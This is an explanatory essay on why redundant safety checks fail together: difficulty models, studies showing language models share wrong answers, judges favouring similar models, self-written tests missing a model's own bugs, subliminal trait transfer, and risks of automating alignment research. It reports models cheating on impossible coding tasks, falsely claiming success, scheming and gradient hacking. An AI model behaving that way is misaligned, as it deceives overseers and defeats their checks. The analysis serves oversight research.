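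One specification can't support a general conclusion, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five 44%. No pair of models was more reliable than the best single model.

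They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. Low overlap in failures therefore does not rule out a common cause. High overlap can also arise from faults that look unrelated.

### Hard cases and the Eckhardt–Lee model

Programs written by people who never communicate or copy from each other can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* by treating each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for a specification. The same reasoning applies to safety checks.

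The *difficulty* θ(x) of an unsafe case x is the probability that a randomly chosen check of a given kind misses it. If a developer draws two such checks independently, their misses on any one case are independent, so the probability that both miss x is θ(x) × θ(x).

But nobody knows in advance which case will come up. Averaged over all unsafe cases, one check misses with probability E[θ], the mean difficulty, and two checks both miss with probability E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

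P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second term is the extra joint misses caused by variation in difficulty. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose 95% of unsafe cases are easy, with a miss probability of θ = 0.01, and 5% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Each check misses 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45% of cases. If failures were independent across all cases, two checks would both miss 0.0345², or 0.12%, of them. The true joint miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 1.26%, more than ten times as high.

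A case that the first check misses is more likely to be hard. Before any check has run, the chance that a case is hard is 5%. After the first check misses it, that chance is 0.025/0.0345, or 72%, and the second check's chance of missing the same case rises from 3.45% to 36.5%. The same thing happens when developers use one check to find and fix problems before they apply another. The first check removes most of the easy cases, so a larger share of the cases left for the second are hard.

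A third check would reduce the joint miss rate only to 0.63%, and each further check would roughly halve it again, because nearly all the remaining cases are hard ones that each check has a 50% chance of catching. If the checks were independent, each addition would cut the rate by a factor of 29. Unlike in the beta-factor model, the joint miss rate in this example has no floor, because every case has some chance of being caught. If some cases could not be caught by any check of this kind, the floor would be their share of all unsafe cases.

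The error correlation φ in this example is 0.34, close to the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine LLM judges. A correlation of that size therefore does not by itself show that checks share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, which is consistent with difficulty contributing to the overlap. Their baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so some of the overlap they report may come from difficulty alone.

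Low miss rates don't protect against this effect. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. Voting among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if the programs failed independently, but seventeen are needed once the variation in difficulty between inputs is taken into account.

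A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single version on very hard cases. If 60% of possible versions fail on a certain input, one version is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more versions raises the failure rate further. If such inputs are common enough, a single version is more reliable overall than a vote.

### When different methods find different cases hard

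Difficulty depends on who or what is doing the work. A case that is hard for people reading a transcript may be easy for a program that searches it for a known pattern. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by different methods. If cases have difficulty θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, then

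P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which methods A and B are the same, so the covariance becomes a variance. With different methods the covariance can be negative, and the two checks then fail together less often than independent checks would.

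In the earlier example, suppose method B also has a difficulty of 0.5 on 5% of cases and 0.01 on the rest. Each check still misses 3.45% of cases, but the joint miss rate depends on which cases are hard for B.

| Cases that are hard for B | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| The same cases that are hard for A | 1.26% |
| Half are also hard for A | 0.66% |
| Unrelated to those that are hard for A | 0.12% |
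| None are hard for A | 0.06% |

The joint miss rate in the last row is half the rate for independent checks. But using methods that differ only partly may not be enough, since checks that share half their hard cases still have a joint miss rate more than five times that of independent checks.

It is doubtful that developers can achieve a negative covariance in practice. According to a review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs. The review calls the second case "rather a contrived one". When one working check is enough, two different but equally reliable methods do better on average than one method used twice, even if the covariance is positive. With majority voting, however, mixing equally reliable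 methods can make the result worse.

Deliberately varying how AI-written programs are produced has helped somewhat. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independence would have given, while groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompt styles from 41% to 44%.

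A different method also has to be accurate enough to improve on a second check by the same method. Suppose method B misses 40% of unsafe cases, regardless of how hard they are for method A. Its misses are independent of A's, but the two together miss 0.4 × 3.45% = 1.38% of cases, slightly more than the 1.26% for two checks by method A. If B missed 30%, the pair would miss 1.04%, and B would be the better second check even though it alone misses nearly nine times as many cases as A. The cost of developing B would also matter.

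### From programs to AI safety checks

The mathematics of difficulty also applies to AI safety checks. Removing a shared model or dataset may reduce joint misses, but some will remain if certain unsafe behaviour is hard for every available method to recognise. However, AI safety lacks several of the conditions that made the software experiments informative.

The most important is a known distribution of cases. Knight and Leveson generated their inputs to match what engineers at Boeing considered realistic use. Nobody has a comparable description of what unsafe behaviour future AI systems will produce or how often each kind will occur. This matters because the joint miss rate depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases. The figures below are for the same two checks, with θ still 0.01 on easy cases and 0.5 on hard ones.

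| Share of hard cases | Miss rate of each check | Joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.26% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 3.45% | 1.26% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 10.8% | 5.0% | 0.40 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

An evaluator who tested the checks on a set with 1% hard cases would report a joint miss rate of 0.26%. If 20% of cases in real use were hard, the rate would be nineteen times as high. The last row shows the result if an attacker learns which cases are hard and uses only those. The checks' errors are then uncorrelated, because every case is equally difficult, but a quarter of the unsafe cases get past both checks. A low φ therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and an evaluator needs to know how the test cases differ from those in real use before applying either φ or the joint miss rate to real use.

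Software researchers could also use a reference program to identify when a version was wrong. Many AI safety questions, such as whether a model would deceive its operators in a new situation, have no equivalent reference. If every check misses an unsafe case, evaluators may never learn that it was unsafe, so the shared misses they most need to count are the hardest to observe.

Evaluators also cannot easily estimate difficulty itself. To find θ for one case, they would need to run many separately developed checks on it, which Littlewood and colleagues consider impractical even for ordinary software. They treat the model as a way to understand dependence, and conclude that developers must measure the reliability of the particular system they have built. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one case in 10,000 takes about 46,000 representative tests without a failure.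 Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the much lower failure rates required of life-critical software, no experiment could justify assuming independence.

The Eckhardt–Lee formula may underestimate how often AI checks fail together, because it assumes that a developer draws each check independently from the population of possible checks. Two LLM judges built on the same model are closer to one draw used twice, so they can both miss a case that most other judges would catch.

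## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, much more often than chance predicts. This matters for safety because developers use models to check other models, and a model is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets. Two contained multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For the third, 20 models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers scored a quarter of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

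For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. HELM questions have three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. Every pair on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

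Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both failed on about 22% of HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A developer who chose them because different companies made them would have gained almost no extra protection against errors.

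When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a company or base architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, this agreement rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, the company effect was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The regression predicts about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The corresponding figures for the Hugging Face leaderboard are 40% and 45%.

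On the résumé task, the gaps between model scores and human scores had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. This figure is harder to interpret because an unusual human score makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

### CAPA, a measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula they named *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, or CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

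CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA calculates the observed agreement on one question by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the products. The average over all questions is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA can therefore distinguish a model that slightly prefers an answer from one that is nearly certain of it.

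If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(n−1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, assuming each model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models would, and a CAPA of 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models agree on 75% of four-option questions. If each is 80% accurate, they would agree on 65.3% by chance, so their CAPA is 0.28. If each is 60% accurate, they would agree on 41.3% by chance, so their CAPA is 0.57. CAPA is higher for the less accurate models because they must share many more wrong answers to reach the same overall agreement.

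The error correlation φ also takes accuracy into account, but it treats two different wrong answers as the same error, while CAPA counts them as a disagreement. This difference disappears for a check that can only flag or pass a case, because each case then has only one wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and in each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects.

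### Models of 2026

Newer models have replaced those in both studies, but their errors are still correlated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a core group of 15, the average φ was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Using models from different families barely lowered φ on MMLU-Pro, where it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

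All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from a mathematics test, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%, so pairwise correlations again understated how often the whole group failed together. But 17 problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model fail a problem.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement among 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

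Pairing models from different families can lower φ without making the two much less likely to miss the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, φ was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, φ also fell, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

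Gorbett and colleagues estimate that a drop in φ of this size lowers joint acceptance by only about one percentage point, while joint acceptance varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs. Using probes to read the models' internal activity, instead of relying on their written answers, reduced joint acceptance from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

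It is less clear whether the rise with capability has continued. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. But five of its six models from 2026 were closed, compared with one of five from 2024, so the paper can't separate the effect of time from that of model type. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor.

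### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

One objection is that better models may share errors only because the questions they still get wrong are hard for everyone or have wrong answer keys. Difficulty can explain why two models fail on the same question, but not why they choose the same wrong option, unless one option is especially tempting. A wrong key explains both, because models that know the true answer will all give it and be marked wrong.

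A few wrong answer keys can make models' agreement on mistakes rise steeply with accuracy. Suppose 3% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each know 60% of the answers will give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the chance rate of a third. For two models that each know 90%, the figure is 73%. CAPA also rises, from 0.02 to 0.19, even though the models share no real weakness.

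Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in question difficulty. Goel and colleagues tested for difficulty by grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was about the same in every group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. However, they averaged over models of all abilities, so the test doesn't show whether CAPA still rises with model accuracy among equally hard questions. Questions with wrong answer keys would also tend to fall in the hardest group, where CAPA rose slightly.

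In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) controlled more strictly for tempting wrong answers. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. When two models both got a question wrong, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to calculate the chance that the two would give the same answer. A wrong answer that attracts most models raises this chance, so two models that share it are not counted as unusually similar.

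They then asked whether models that write similarly also make the same mistakes. For each pair, they took responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program could shrink the two models' texts together than separately, correcting for text length and character frequency. Pairs whose texts had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even among pairs of similar accuracy whose answers were similar in meaning. The average partial correlation was −0.22, a modest effect. Flawed questions don't explain this well, since every pair faced the same questions. But we can't tell from this result how much of the total agreement the questions cause.

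Gorbett and colleagues also found shared errors that can be identified without an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to answer yes, such contradictions made up between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers.

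Another possible flaw in multiple-choice tests is that models may favour certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models and found a pattern that followed the letters, but the pattern depended on one small model. Errors also correlate on questions without answer letters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59 when the models estimated unknown quantities.

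Wrong answer keys and hard questions may therefore partly explain why shared errors rise with accuracy, but they cannot explain all the shared errors. These studies do not establish how much of the rise comes from these two causes.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why different models make the same mistakes. Controlled experiments directly support only one, which is training on another model's outputs. The evidence for the others comes from comparing existing models, which differ in many ways at once.

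**Shared base models.** Many developers adapt an existing model instead of training a new one, and the adapted models are likely to keep its mistakes. In the HELM data, a Llama model that can read images and the text-only model it appears to build on gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But a shared base can't explain agreement between models trained separately.

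Using a different network design may make models' mistakes slightly less similar. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, which does not use the transformer design of most language models, with two transformers from other developers. Mamba's CAPA with those two models was 0.01 to 0.02, while a Falcon3 transformer's was 0.02 to 0.04. The comparison covered only a few models, and Mamba was more similar to the transformer from its own developer than to the other two.

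Models learn from much of the same public text, so a common misconception could reach all of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four models all answered the same 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems incorrectly. Their wrong answers matched automatically because each question had only two possible answers. Errors in shared text could explain why the models failed on the same questions, but so could other causes. Separating these causes would require training similar models on different texts.

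Forecasting errors suggest that models make the same mistakes partly for reasons other than shared knowledge. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models and found that the average correlation between their squared errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62 for events after their training data ended. The models could not have read the outcomes of these events, so they may have made similar cautious guesses. But part of the correlation arises simply because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

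**Similar preference training.** After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose more steeply with accuracy among models with this later training. CAPA between a Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Between the same Falcon3 model and a Mistral model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16. These comparisons do not separate the effects of instruction training and preference training. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar instruction data, but they did not test this.

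**Training on other models' outputs.** In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. *ErrOPD* (2026) tests whether students acquire faults deliberately given to their teachers. One teacher ended its lists too early in 48% of samples, and its student did so in 25% after training with one of the methods tested. Another teacher inserted a made-up ID in 18.5% of its lists. Its student learned to stop copying the real ID at that point, but did not learn to write the made-up one. Distillation can therefore make two models fail on the same cases even if their wrong answers differ.

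Training a model on the outputs of several others may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, and warns that this weakens the case for mixing their outputs.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire traits that its training data do not visibly contain, an effect called *subliminal learning* that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After discarding any output that was not a plain list of numbers, they trained a student on 10,000 of these lists. The student started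 as a copy of the same original model as the teacher. A control student learned from lists from a teacher that had not received the instruction.

With Qwen2.5-7B, students usually named the teacher's favourite animal more often than the control did. The effect was larger for politicians. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after control training, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher that preferred him. Reading the lists would probably not reveal the problem, since a classifier van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell one teacher's lists from the control lists did barely better than chance.

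The effect varies with the model and the animal preferred. It was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen students moved away from the teacher's preference when it was for elephants, dogs or tigers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in eight other tasks. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

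Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in a certain direction, and that the student learns the same shift. When the researchers could not produce a trait by adding such a shift directly, the trait also failed to pass to students. The shifts worked less well on text from a different model, which would explain why transmission between unrelated models is less reliable.

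*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that reduces computing needs by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The reproduction and the eight further tasks all used LoRA, so they don't show whether the effect occurs without it. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them, so that training may have used LoRA too.

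Subliminal learning is a concern when one model generates training data for another that will later check it. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could pick up a tendency towards misaligned behaviour this way, as well as harmless preferences. But subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured across companies, because number lists mostly failed to transmit traits between different models. Ordinary prose may transmit them more reliably. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which prose passed a trait between different architectures.

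### Effects on hiring, training and judging

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to study the effects of shared errors. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job and therefore correctly excluded.

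In a second simulation, each employer had one vacancy and competed for applicants. Employers hired the best people when each used one of five recent models, all made by different companies. These models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from.

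Similarity also affects *weak-to-strong training*, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Training on the weak supervisors' labels raised the stronger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors themselves. The stronger models gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors (r = −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy).

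Another test suggests that the stronger models learned some things their supervisors knew and they didn't. Goel and colleagues took questions that a supervisor got right but that the stronger model got wrong even after training on correct labels. After training on the supervisor's labels instead, the stronger model answered 42% of these correctly, compared with about 12% of the questions that both had got wrong. But similarity varied mostly between tasks and little between pairs of models, so some other feature of the tasks may explain part of the link between similarity and improvement.

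When one model grades another, the errors they share make the graded model look better than it is. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key and used them to grade the rest. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was incorrect.

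Goel and colleagues found the same bias when judges graded written answers without a key. They compared nine judges with 39 models and measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% compared with 41%). Excluding a judge from the models it ranks, as leaderboards often do, does not remove its bias towards other models that resemble it.

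## What goes wrong when AI models produce both the research and the checks on it?

When one AI model does a piece of work and checks it, a single misunderstanding can get past every check. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that writes durations in short form. The specification requires the function to leave out any unit that is zero, so one hour should appear as "1h". The model overlooks this rule and writes code that produces "1h 0m 0s". It then writes a test that expects "1h 0m 0s", and the code passes. When the developer asks for a review, the model compares the code with the same mistaken reading of the specification and approves it.

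In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) found that a model that did not know the rule about zero units wrote tests that wrongly expected "1h 0m 0s". The repair step then changed the code to pass those tests. None of the resulting programs were correct, whereas all of them were when the test writer knew the rule.

### How often do a model's tests miss its own bugs?

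Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for standard programming tasks. They kept the programs that gave wrong answers, dropped those with obvious faults, and chose the one whose fault was hardest to catch for each task. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty programs. A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

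Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. All five models did better in the fresh conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to verify its tests afterwards, did not close the gap. Tests written with the code in view often triggered the faulty behaviour without detecting it, which suggests that they counted the wrong output as correct.

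The same model wrote the tests in both conditions, so the difference comes from seeing the faulty code, not from using one model twice. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same effect with real bugs in 318 Java methods. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same contents, even if Java stored them as different types of object. The buggy version returned false whenever the types differed, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring that result. Models did better when they first described what the method was meant to do and then wrote tests from that description, but only if the researchers took the code away.

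The tests in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues missed three quarters of the faults even when they were written in a fresh conversation. One possible reason is that the code writer and the test writer are both missing the same information. Haeri and Ghelichi tested this with 30 buggy programs whose short task descriptions left out rules about unusual inputs. One model wrote all the tests without seeing the code.

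| What the test writer received | Bugs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 |
| The short description, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The short description, with instructions to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

More tests barely helped, because each new test lacked the same rules. The researchers chose tasks with gaps in their descriptions, so these figures show how much missing information can matter, not how often it is missing. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, they found no bugs in 45 programs. The full specification can also become a common cause of missed bugs. When the researchers deleted its rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 bugs.

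A complete specification doesn't guarantee good tests either. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications for 165 applications and planted faults that each broke one requirement. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote tests that caught 55.5% of the faults, although its own programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests. If a developer thought a program had an even chance of containing one such fault, a pass on the agent's tests would lower that chance only to about 31%. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with specifications and fault-triggering inputs.

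Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests written by four models and found that the tests concentrated on normal inputs and expected outcomes. Human-written tests were already known to have this bias.

### Are models especially blind to their own mistakes?

It is less clear that using a different model for the checks would help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not confirm that all the Claude records were unedited model output.

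Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, had four models repair programs after software updates and write inputs for testing the repairs. On 21 tasks, a model's inputs were no worse at catching its own bad repairs than at catching another model's. Inputs from the strongest model worked best. However, the expected outputs came from the old program, so a model's false belief about the right answer could not enter the tests through them. In another part of the study, models wrote whole programs. One input that the researchers had prepared caught 8 of the 9 wrong programs that had passed gpt-oss-20b's own tests, but this result did not hold for a second model.

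A model's tests might even be well suited to catching its own errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that models' coding errors are much more alike than people's, and that model-written tests focus on the kinds of errors models make and neglect the kinds people make.

A model's tests may therefore miss its bugs because it is blind to its own mistakes in particular, or because they would miss many bugs whoever wrote the code. Ghanem proposes a measure that could separate these explanations:

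coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the model's own flaws / miss rate on flaws from elsewhere.

If a model's tests miss 60% of its own bugs and 30% of bugs that other people planted, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2. If 10% of the model's programs contain a bug, then 6% of its programs contain a bug but pass the tests, twice the 3% we would expect from the planted bugs. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of bugs are equally hard to find. Konstantinou and colleagues measured only how well tests caught a model's own bugs, and Egashira and colleagues used only planted ones. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't calculate the ratio by combining their results.

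Ghanem expects the ratio to exceed 1 when the same model, or similarly trained models, both write and check software, because a model is unlikely to flag patterns it treats as normal. A ratio indistinguishable from 1 would refute this prediction. Ghanem also predicts the effect will be strongest for flaws in what the software means and weaker for flaws in its form.

Automated checking can still be effective. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities. Ghanem accepts this result, but it doesn't show how well a model finds flaws it introduced itself.

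One objection to human review is that people also share training and habits, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Ghanem replies that what matters is whether a reviewer tends to miss the particular flaws the builder makes. People and models learn differently, so their errors should overlap less than two models' errors would. The evidence for this is indirect. Inputs altered to fool machine classifiers mislead people much less, and only under severe time pressure. Ghanem would also keep people in charge of specifications, since code and checks can both conform to a wrong one.

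### The argument about automated alignment research

Research on AI safety is harder to check than code, because there is often no correct program to compare it with. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine what this means for a plan to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Under the plan, people and copies of one AI agent study the agent's successor and decide whether it is safe to deploy. The successor then helps to assess the next agent. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, assume that the agents do not sabotage the work, and argue that the plan could still fail:

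1. Before deploying a new agent, developers need an accurate estimate of the chance that it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors.
3. Errors in these tasks will therefore go undetected, whether people do the research or agents trained on people's judgements.
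4. Such errors will probably be harder to find in automated research than in human research.
5. Later experience may not correct them in time, because the first sign of an error could be a catastrophe.

Developers could then become confident that a dangerous system is safe, even though no one tried to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do these tasks reliably before developers depend on them.

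Some errors lie in a single piece of research. An agent might run an honesty test correctly but wrongly conclude that a model that passes will be honest in real use. Other errors arise when someone combines pieces of research that are each correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. Each paper may be right about what follows from the theory, but if the theory is false, the evidence in all ten may fail together.

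Bowkis and colleagues trace shared uncertainty to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents share weights, data and training methods, and they can all inherit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. Human reviewers also share biases. The research process leads both people and agents to use the same assumptions, methods and concepts. If a whole field accepts a theory, new agents and reviewers would still rely on it.

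Dependence between studies can also appear suddenly when a model gains a new ability. Many studies may assume that a model cannot deliberately influence how training changes it, which is known as gradient hacking. If the next model can, all of those studies fail at once, and developers could not have predicted this from correlations measured on earlier models. Developers could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chose the papers, the developers would have to trust its choice.

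Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to find in automated research:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice.
- Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the test to the model.
- Shared training may make agents' research more correlated than that of different people.
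- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers hurry and overlook complex connections.
- Agents may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

### Which premises have evidence?

There is good evidence that current models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The claims that errors will become harder to catch and that agents will use arguments people can't follow are forecasts.

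The evidence on correlation is less complete. Different models often make the same mistakes, and the coding experiments show that an error in the work can spread to the check on it. These findings don't establish that errors are more correlated in AI research than in human research, which would require a direct comparison.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to overlook unfamiliar errors, while Ghanem expects people to be useful because their errors differ from a model's. Both could be right, because a reviewer who misses 60% of a model's errors at random is independent of the model but still a poor check.

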